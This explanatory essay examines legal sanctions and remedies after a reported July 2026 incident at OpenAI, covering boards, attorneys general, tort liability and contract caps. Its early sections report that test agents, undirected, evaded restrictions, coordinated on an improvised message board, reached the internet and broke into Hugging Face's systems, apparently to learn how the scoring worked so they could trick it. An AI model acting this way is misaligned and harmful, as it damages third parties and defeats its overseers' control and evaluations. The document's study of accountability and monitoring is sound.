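# Sanctions and remedies for serious misconduct by an AI developer

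## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and who can impose a sanction

When a company's carelessness or dishonesty harms outsiders, courts, public officials and the company's owners can replace its leaders, make it pay, or restrict what it does. A sanction is any loss or restriction that a company or its leaders bear because of misconduct. A remedy is what a court or an agreement provides to repair a wrong or prevent it from happening again. Many measures are both. For example, an order to pay a victim repairs the harm and costs the company money.

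These responses are far older than artificial intelligence (AI), but an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 raised the question of how they should apply to an AI developer. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that develops ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, which are AI systems that use software tools and work through long tasks with little human direction. Although nobody at OpenAI told them to, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, during the test. Within four months of OpenAI's admission, a Senate subcommittee, a federal agency and more than a dozen states had opened inquiries or demanded answers, and California had sued.

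### What happened and what OpenAI decided

Most public knowledge of OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. On 26 August, the company published both a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. Hugging Face, the victim, first described the incident in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The following sequence comes from these documents.

| Date (2026) | Event or decision |
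|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity knocks out an internal service. Responders find signs of an administrator-level break-in, take the service offline and rebuild it with tighter controls. |
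| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet. |
| 9–13 July | The agents carry out the intrusion. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected. |
| 19–20 July | After another alert OpenAI begins stopping the tests, finds the connection and tells Hugging Face. |
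| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' involvement. |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved, then stops all training and use of the main one. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down. |

Hugging Face and OpenAI report different lengths for the intrusion because they count from different dates. Hugging Face counts from 9 July, when the agents were still working through other companies' services. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own production systems to 11–13 July.

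OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the unapproved message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack (Greenblatt of Redwood, 2026). The agents exchanged about 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 separate actions from its records, according to its reconstruction, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

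OpenAI limited the outside review to the period from 7 to 13 July, which includes the attack but excludes the warnings in May and June and the shutdowns at the end of July. As a result, the investigators with the best access studied the agents closely but had little to report on the managers. This gap matters a good deal for sanctions because anyone judging the company's conduct in those other weeks has to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish, at least until an inquiry with the power to compel documents publishes its findings.

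### Why this counts as an operational failure

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed." This accurately describes the agents, but it leaves open whether OpenAI itself acted properly.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that words like "rogue" draw investigators' attention to the model's behavior and away from management's decisions. They classify the incident as a conventional failure of operational and technical safeguards, a kind of failure for which companies are already accountable. Operational safeguards here include what a company monitors, who is told of a warning, and who has the authority to stop the work.

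Most of the evidence for their view comes from OpenAI's own account. The company already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve detection of exactly these behaviors, but some monitoring would still have been better than none.

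The responders of 27 June had identified the improvised message board. According to the same technical report, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know the board existed in early July, when they were deciding how to respond to the next alert.

Parts of OpenAI's defense are sound. It switched off some safeguards on purpose, because a test of a model's most dangerous capabilities is inaccurate if filters block the model's attempts. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found before it restarted the tests. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

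This defense is much stronger for May than for July. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI's staff had by then seen agents get around their restrictions three times in six weeks. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. The need for a realistic test does not explain the missing monitoring either, since OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests of this kind on models at this level. Nguyen and colleagues overstate their case in places. They describe a gap of roughly nine weeks between the first sign of trouble and the final shutdown, but OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, ten days before it found the last running version.

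OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response," but in the technical report of the same day it used "could" instead of "should." A court deciding whether the company was careless would notice the difference, because "should" comes close to conceding that a careful company would have acted sooner.

### Harm, risk and misleading statements

A sanction for an incident like this may be based on the harm the company did, the risk it created, or what it told the public about its safety. These differ greatly in seriousness here, and much of the disagreement about what OpenAI deserves comes from people judging the company on different ones.

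The known harm is modest. The agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names suggested a connection with the test. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the units that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took many credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and packages, but it had to rebuild machines, replace its credentials, bring in forensic specialists and advise its users to replace their access tokens. It did not give the cost of this work in its disclosure, though its chief executive later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, as reported in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported smaller intrusions elsewhere, in which the agents used four accounts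 on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The incident was in large part a near miss, because it caused little harm but could have caused much more. The agents held credentials for Hugging Face's production databases and had enough access to alter parts of its computing infrastructure. They also proposed a change to its private source code, which never reached a release. More than 18 million developers use the platform, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so a harmful change that was released could have spread widely. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar failure that ends in an attack on a bank or a hospital. A sanction based on actual losses will miss most of what alarmed people about the incident, because victims cannot claim compensation for a disaster that did not happen.

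A company that misleads the public about its practices commits a separate wrong from causing harm, and it can do either without the other. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September about evidence of a "more sprawling and significant campaign" by the agents than the company had disclosed. No court has yet tested these claims. If they prove true, their seriousness will depend on what OpenAI knew when it made its statements, and hardly at all on what Hugging Face spent on the clean-up.

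### What a sanction is for

People who call for a sanction usually have one or more of four aims. They may want to compensate those who lost something, or to deter this company and others by ensuring that misconduct leaves a company worse off. They may also want to prevent repetition by changing how this company works or who runs it, or to condemn the conduct by having a public authority declare it wrong.

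Compensatory damages compensate victims for their losses, and punitive damages are an extra sum the claimant receives, meant to punish and deter. A civil penalty is a fine paid to the state without a criminal conviction, often at a set amount per violation. Disgorgement is an order to surrender profits from wrongful conduct. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a monitor is an outside person who checks that the company obeys such an order or a settlement.

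An invented example shows that the aims can require different measures. Suppose that proper oversight of a dangerous test costs $20 million. A company goes without it, and the resulting intrusion costs the victim $5 million to clean up. With worse luck, it would have cost $500 million. Compensation requires a payment of $5 million. That would still leave the company $15 million better off than if it had been careful, so deterrence requires a larger payment that reflects the damage the company risked as well as the damage it caused. Neither payment puts oversight in place before the next test. Someone has to order the company to install it, or replace the people who decided to go without it. The company could accept all of these measures in a settlement without admitting wrongdoing, which would disappoint anyone whose aim was to condemn its conduct.

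### Who can act, and by what power

The board of directors can act fastest, since it can dismiss executives, cut their pay or halt a project without going to court. At OpenAI, the relevant board is that of OpenAI Group PBC. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints its directors and can remove them, so the foundation ultimately decides whether to change the company's leadership. The foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety practices and received briefings on the response to the incident.

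PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. This structure gives directors legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit. But under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI Group, the public purpose creates no enforceable duty to the general public, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance it against other interests. Hugging Face therefore could not sue OpenAI merely for neglecting its mission.

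Investors can refuse the company new money, sell their shares, or in some cases sue the directors on the company's behalf. They also have limited liability, which means they normally lose no more than they invested. If a judgment bankrupts the company, someone who invested $1 million can lose all of it, but victims cannot recover the rest of their damages from that investor. A company whose assets cannot cover the damages a court could order is called judgment-proof, and its victims bear the remaining loss. Limited liability does not protect people from liability for their own wrongdoing. In a separate suit over harm to Floridians, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct."

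Injured parties can sue for damages. In this case they include Hugging Face, the owners of the five datasets and perhaps the holders of the accounts that the agents used elsewhere. But they may choose not to sue. Hugging Face works with OpenAI, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration on the day OpenAI admitted its part in the incident. Private lawsuits will do little to deter misconduct if victims would rather work with the developer than sue it.

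State attorneys general can act whether or not the victim wants them to, because they enforce consumer-protection and data-privacy laws on behalf of the public. They can also demand documents before they sue. Fifteen of them, led by Iowa, wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. They demanded that it preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests in question until it could show that it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI later dismissed three researchers who, by Nguyen and colleagues' account, had raised alarms about its internal processes. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues also count Montana and Florida among the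 states with inquiries. California opened an investigation in September, served its subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. Its attorney general has additional leverage over the company because OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure was tied to an agreement with his office, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED noted.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency has also demanded documents about recent safety incidents. The FTC usually responds to a first offense with an order, with fines if the company later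 breaks it.

Federal prosecutors could in principle bring criminal charges, the strongest form of condemnation available. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Schneier has asked why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the incident with the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control after a graduate student released it in 1988. The comparison is apt, but it may help OpenAI. An appeals court upheld the student's conviction in 1991 because he had meant to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly pointed out that the offense requires someone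 to hack "knowingly." A prosecutor would have to show that somebody did, and even gross carelessness would probably not be enough.

Legislatures can compel testimony and write new rules, but the US Constitution forbids them from punishing a particular company by statute for its past conduct. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless," complained that the company had redacted important details from its report, and set a deadline of 1 October for answers to 16 questions (Solender and Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the House called for hearings, a full investigation of OpenAI's culpability and federal safety rules.

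With so many bodies able to act, the argument is mostly about which measures they should choose. Five positions are worth testing:

- Directors and executives should lose their posts, because people in those posts decided what to monitor and when to resume.
- The company should pay everyone whom it harmed, in full, because the cost of a failed experiment belongs with whoever ran it.
- The company should pay fines and give up its profits from the misconduct, because compensation alone can leave carelessness profitable.
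- A court should order changes to the company's operations, or halt the dangerous ones, because money does not make the next test safe.
- Authorities should hold back from severe sanctions, because these may discourage companies from testing their models and disclosing what goes wrong, and may punish one developer for a problem that all of them share.

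## The case for replacing directors and executives

The case for new leadership rests on two decisions that people at OpenAI made before the intrusion. They chose to run the tests without the company's monitoring software, and to restart them on 7 July despite earlier warnings. If the company only pays for the damage, the same people, under the same supervisors, will decide how to run the next dangerous test.

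A fine on the company has little effect on its directors and executives. Shareholders bear it through the value of their shares, and most had no say in the company's testing. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion, so a fine of $1 billion would cost the owners about 0.12% of their holdings. Part of the loss would fall on a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which held 26% of the company after the restructuring of October 2025. An owner with that share would bear about $260 million of the fine. An executive who might lose a job, a bonus or the right to run another company has a much stronger reason to be careful.

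Employees also learn from who leaves. If they see that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers who had reportedly raised alarms, while the managers responsible stayed, they will probably keep their next concern to themselves.

Finding the right people to remove is difficult. OpenAI's timeline does not name those who approved the restart, and according to OpenAI, its security leaders had not heard everything the June responders knew. It would be unfair to dismiss a chief executive for ignoring warnings that never reached him. But a chief executive is responsible for how the company passes on warnings and for whether anyone monitors its riskiest work. A board can dismiss someone for managing these badly without proving that anyone broke the law, while courts and public officials need much stronger grounds.

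### The foundation and the company's board

The foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, without a court order or a finding of misconduct.

In practice, the foundation's directors would mostly be removing themselves from the company's board. When OpenAI restructured, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, concluded in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless." In July 2026, the foundation added two more directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer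 (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

The nonprofit's board has used its power once, when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Since then its Safety and Security Committee has at least been willing to slow the company down. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested model delays twice, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted.

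The committee's part in the July failure is harder to judge. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It was therefore supervising an inquiry into practices that it already had a duty to oversee. By September OpenAI had not disclosed whether it had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If it had, the committee's members have to explain why they let testing continue, but otherwise the executives who left them uninformed bear more of the responsibility. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help these part-time directors oversee the company, and the foundation had no chief executive of its own.

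### What the October 2025 agreements require

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy both before it could turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. They agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments. California's are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware issued a parallel statement, which the state summarized in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both confirm the foundation's power over the company's directors. These other terms matter most for a dispute over leadership:

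- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and the company must sign a contract giving it an effective right of approval over safety and security actions.
- The committee can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
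- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- Within a year, a second foundation director must also stay off the company's board.

The power to halt a release does not clearly cover the July incident, because the agents escaped during an internal test. The committee also oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment," which should include testing. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right of approval or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could have forbidden the restart on 7 July.

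The California agreement contains no penalty for a breach and gives the state no new right to remove anyone. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where California could presumably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. The attorney general kept all his existing powers, and he made his consent conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate information and omitted nothing important. In May, two months before the intrusion, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of labor, philanthropic and civic groups, cited this condition and asked him to revisit the deal because evidence from a trial suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts. Reversing a restructuring after investors have relied on it would be very disruptive, so the condition is probably more useful to the state as leverage than as a basis for a lawsuit.

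It would also be hard to prove that the July tests breached the agreement. The rule about considering only the mission binds directors, but the known decisions came from staff. Even if directors approved the restart, California would need evidence of their reasons. Rushing the tests to meet a commercial release date would look like a breach, whereas an honest but mistaken belief that the repairs were good enough would not. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this rule, and the public evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

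OpenAI had not yet named the second independent foundation director when that assessment appeared in September. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In its announcement, the foundation linked the appointment to the 2025 commitments and praised people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions." One or two such directors can ask awkward questions, but the other directors can outvote them.

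### A state's power over the foundation's directors

A state can ask a court to remove the foundation's own directors without waiting for the foundation to act. Section 5223 of California's Corporations Code lets a court remove a charity's director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, and bar that person from returning for a time. In an April court filing, OpenAI (2026) relied on this section to argue that only another director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general may request a removal, in effect conceding that the attorney general can.

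California has precedents for removing a charity's directors. In 2018 a court removed the directors of the Wounded Warriors Support Group after a jury verdict, and in 2013 directors of Help Hospitalized Veterans left under a settlement. Both cases concerned the raising and spending of donations, where misconduct shows up in the accounts. Failing to supervise a software test is much less like what courts usually call an abuse of authority. OpenAI could also argue that Delaware law should decide who sits on the board, since the foundation is a Delaware corporation.

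Delaware's attorney general could still sue the foundation's directors for breaching their duties, because she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice. In principle, as Not For Private Gain argues, either state could also intervene if the foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission. To replace the chief executive, a state would still have to work down from the foundation's directors to the company's directors and then to the executives. It could more easily negotiate a resignation by threatening to sue.

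### Shareholder votes and Anthropic's trust

Shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but they would struggle to do it against the foundation's wishes. At the restructuring, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carries one vote and the foundation objects, removal would need the votes of about nine-tenths of the other shares, so Microsoft could block it by not voting. Even if the vote succeeded, shareholders could remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the foundation would choose the replacements.

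Investors with the power to remove directors may not be the best judges of a safety failure. They could as easily remove a director for delaying a profitable model. Not For Private Gain therefore counts this power as a weakness in the structure.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, gives a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the trust's share of the board would grow in stages to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They are also not its directors, so they could replace a director without having to vote themselves out, which avoids OpenAI's main problem.

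The trust has weaknesses that OpenAI's foundation lacks. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Unlike the foundation, the trust is also not a charity supervised by an attorney general who can intervene. Its designers left enforcement to the company and to groups of long-standing shareholders, so no one can go to court for the public if the trustees neglect their job. Anthropic does, however, separate oversight from management better than OpenAI does. Christiano, who was one of the trust's first trustees, has seen both arrangements from the inside.

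### What Musk asked a court to do

In a case unrelated to the intrusion, Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, has already asked a court to remove its leaders. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, betrayed the charity he had helped fund when they built a business on top of it.

Until April 2026, Musk's lawyers sought one remedy, the surrender of more than $100 billion to Musk himself. Three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, instead asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both Altman and Brockman from their posts at the company. He also asked that the two men give their personal gains to the charity, and that Microsoft and other investors return theirs. Finally, he asked the court to undo the restructuring and hold OpenAI to its founding commitments under continuing supervision.

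OpenAI replied that Musk had never asked for removal in his pleadings and had no right to do so. The court had already ruled that he could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. OpenAI also objected that a judge would have to police its business decisions indefinitely and would displace the two attorneys general who already supervised it. This objection is strong against the supervision Musk wanted but much weaker against removal, which a court can order once without overseeing the company afterward.

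After a three-week trial in May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The verdict came during a hearing on possible remedies, and the dismissal meant that the court never had to choose one. The jurors did not consider whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk's lawyer said that he would appeal.

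The result therefore neither clears OpenAI's leaders nor shows that a court would refuse to remove them. Someone suing over the July intrusion would easily meet the filing deadline, but would still face the objection about who may sue unless they held office at OpenAI or in a state government.

### Bans on serving as a director or officer

Removal from one company does not stop a person from running another. In the United States, a federal court usually imposes any ban on doing so, at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. The SEC must prove that the person committed securities fraud and is unfit to serve. In 2018 Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, accepted a ten-year ban after the SEC accused her of deceiving investors.

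Such a ban applies only to companies that file public reports with the SEC. Holmes's company was private, so the SEC also made her give up voting control of it. OpenAI is private too, but it reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and an executive under a ban could not lead it after that. Careless testing alone would not justify a ban, because the SEC would have to show that somebody misled investors, for example about how often OpenAI had lost control of its models. British courts can disqualify an unfit director from managing any company, public or private, for up to 15 years.

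US regulators have a milder alternative that may suit this kind of failure better. After hackers stole data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, the Federal Trade Commission issued an order in 2023 that also bound its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. The order did not bar him from working, but if he runs another business that collects data on enough people, he must set up a security program there.

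### When directors are liable for poor oversight

Directors who keep their posts may still face a lawsuit over how they supervised the company. Delaware's rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company. As the state's Supreme Court restated it ten years later, directors are liable for failed oversight in either of two situations:

- They utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to the board.
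- They had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so did not learn of problems that needed their attention.

In both situations the directors must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. A shareholder usually brings the claim on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company, so Hugging Face would receive nothing.

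Shareholder lawsuits over a board's oversight of safety can succeed, as the Boeing case shows. Two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed their claim to proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with safety experience and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

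The Boeing directors' insurers paid the whole sum, so the directors lost time and reputation but none of their own money. This badly weakens the claim that lawsuits make decision-makers feel the cost.

OpenAI's directors are in a stronger legal position than Boeing's were. They have a safety committee that has delayed models, and its chair can attend the company's board meetings. A shareholder would therefore have to prove that directors knew of the escapes in May and June and deliberately did nothing. No public evidence shows this. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a similar claim against directors of SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. He found the board's oversight of cybersecurity poor, but saw no sign of bad faith.

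Executives may be more exposed to legal claims than directors. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that officers also have a duty of oversight, limited to their own areas of responsibility. An OpenAI executive in charge of security or testing would have been much closer to the June alert than any director. The current inquiries could establish who that executive was and what they knew.

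### Recovering pay and suing executives personally

A board can also penalize executives through their pay. US stock exchanges require listed companies to recover bonuses based on faulty accounts, whether or not the executive was to blame. A safety failure does not trigger this rule, and OpenAI is not listed. Its board could still write broader terms into executives' contracts and cancel shares they have not yet earned. Wells Fargo's board took back tens of millions of dollars from its former chief executive after the bank's fake-accounts scandal. The threat of losing pay could matter a great deal to executives with large shareholdings, but it might have little effect on Altman, who told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no OpenAI shares and earned only enough to qualify for health insurance.

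Florida is testing a more direct approach in a suit it filed against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, before the intrusion, over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. The suit alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective products, fraud and public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to its protections for minors.

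An officer is generally liable for wrongs he took part in or directed, not because of his job title. The Florida Attorney General's Office therefore alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release.

The same theory would work poorly for the July incident. Nothing public shows that Altman took part in the decision to resume testing. A rule based on personal participation could instead fall on the engineers and on-call staff who made the immediate decisions, although they had the least control over budgets and deadlines. The Caremark rule is aimed at the top of the company but requires bad faith. A senior manager who carelessly built a poor system for passing on warnings and left its daily operation to others could escape liability under both rules. A board can dismiss that manager immediately, which is the best reason to prefer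 removal to a lawsuit.

### Whether anyone has asked for a new board

Since July 2026, no public authority or organized campaign appears to have called for replacing OpenAI's board. The closest demand came from Not For Private Gain, which wanted the foundation to have an independent chief executive and a second director who serves only the foundation. In April 2025, before the restructuring, the same campaign had gone further, suggesting that the attorneys general might remove directors if the nonprofit's board proved unfit to oversee the company.

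Most others have asked for information. Advocacy groups called for a congressional investigation and stronger federal oversight in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). A separate coalition asked the Trump administration for an independent inquiry (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators" only six days of supervised access.

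Investigators could still build a case against individuals. The 15 state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August asked for records of employees' concerns and of the personnel who knew about the events, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Those records could show who approved the 7 July restart and what they had been told.

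## The case for compensating those harmed

Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and hire forensic specialists because of a test it had no part in, and replacing whoever approved the July restart would not make up for that. OpenAI chose to run the test and stood to gain from the results. The argument for compensation is that a company that creates a risk for profit should pay for the resulting harm, because otherwise outsiders subsidize its research.

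Supporters of compensation also think that victims should be paid before the state. In lawsuits by states, the money often goes to the state instead. Civil penalties go to the state, and consumers have nothing to claim, according to Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. California's suit over the July intrusion does ask for restitution, as Xinhua reported, but restitution returns money or property that the defendant took from someone. OpenAI caused Hugging Face's repair costs but did not receive that money, so Hugging Face might get nothing even if California won its whole case. Hugging Face would probably have to sue for damages itself to recover those costs.

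### What a claimant must prove

The usual claim is negligence, which means carelessness that harms someone. A claimant has to prove four things:

- The defendant had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the claimant's position.
- It breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been.
- The breach caused the harm, and the harm was a foreseeable kind of result.
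- The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognizes and a court can measure.

Hugging Face would have little trouble showing who caused the harm, because OpenAI has admitted that its models broke in. A California law in force since January 2026 also stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm."

Courts often decide whether a defendant was careless by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose monitoring a test costs $1 million and would remove a 5% chance of a $100 million intrusion. The expected loss is $5 million, so a company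 that skips the monitoring is careless. OpenAI already used monitoring software on other work, which suggests that B was low. By 7 July, its staff had seen agents get around their restrictions three times, so they had little reason to treat P as negligible. The California Attorney General's *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable."

Duty can be hard to prove because courts limit claims for purely financial losses. In 2015 a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of people from their homes. California's Supreme Court later held that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when their customers left. Hugging Face has a stronger claim than those businesses because the agents broke into its own machines. But the rule would apply to a software developer who lost a week's work because Hugging Face had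 to shut down.

OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face shares the blame. The agents got in through flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, which it has since fixed. They also used leaked Hugging Face credentials, according to a complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In a negligence case, a California jury can divide responsibility by percentage. If the jury found Hugging Face 20% to blame for a $10 million loss, OpenAI would owe $8 million.

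### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, the claimant must prove causation and loss, but not carelessness. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to defective products. A company whose blasting cracks a neighbor's walls must pay for the damage no matter how careful it was.

The economic argument for strict liability is that it makes a company account for the harm that remains after it has taken every reasonable precaution. Suppose a test is worth $10 million to a developer but has an expected harm to outsiders of $12 million, even when run carefully. Under negligence, a careful developer pays for none of that harm, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $2 million, so it cancels the test or finds a safer way to run it. The weakness of the argument is that tests may also benefit the public. If this test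 would also warn everyone else about a dangerous model, and that warning was worth $5 million to them, the test would be worth running, but strict liability would have stopped it.

The rule on defective products fits the July intrusion badly because Hugging Face was not injured by something OpenAI had sold, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The rule on dangerous activities looks more promising, but courts ask whether an activity stays highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Hugging Face's own evidence that ordinary monitoring would have prevented the breach would therefore weaken its argument that care is not enough. To support that argument, Hugging Face could cite the security experts in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), who expect such events to continue because they consider advanced AI fundamentally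 uncontrollable.

People who say that ChatGPT itself harmed them can use the product rule more easily, and their lawyers usually plead negligence as well. The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) brings both kinds of claim, each over the product's design and over a failure to warn. In practice the two can involve similar tests. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that a court would weigh an alleged defect against what a fix would do to the product, which is similar to Hand's formula.

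### Why customers may recover less than strangers

A company can use a contract to limit what its customers may claim. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use for consumers capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. They also sent most disputes with US users to private arbitration and barred class actions. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even for a loss of $50,000. California courts will not enforce a cap like this if the company caused the harm deliberately, but they often will if it was merely careless.

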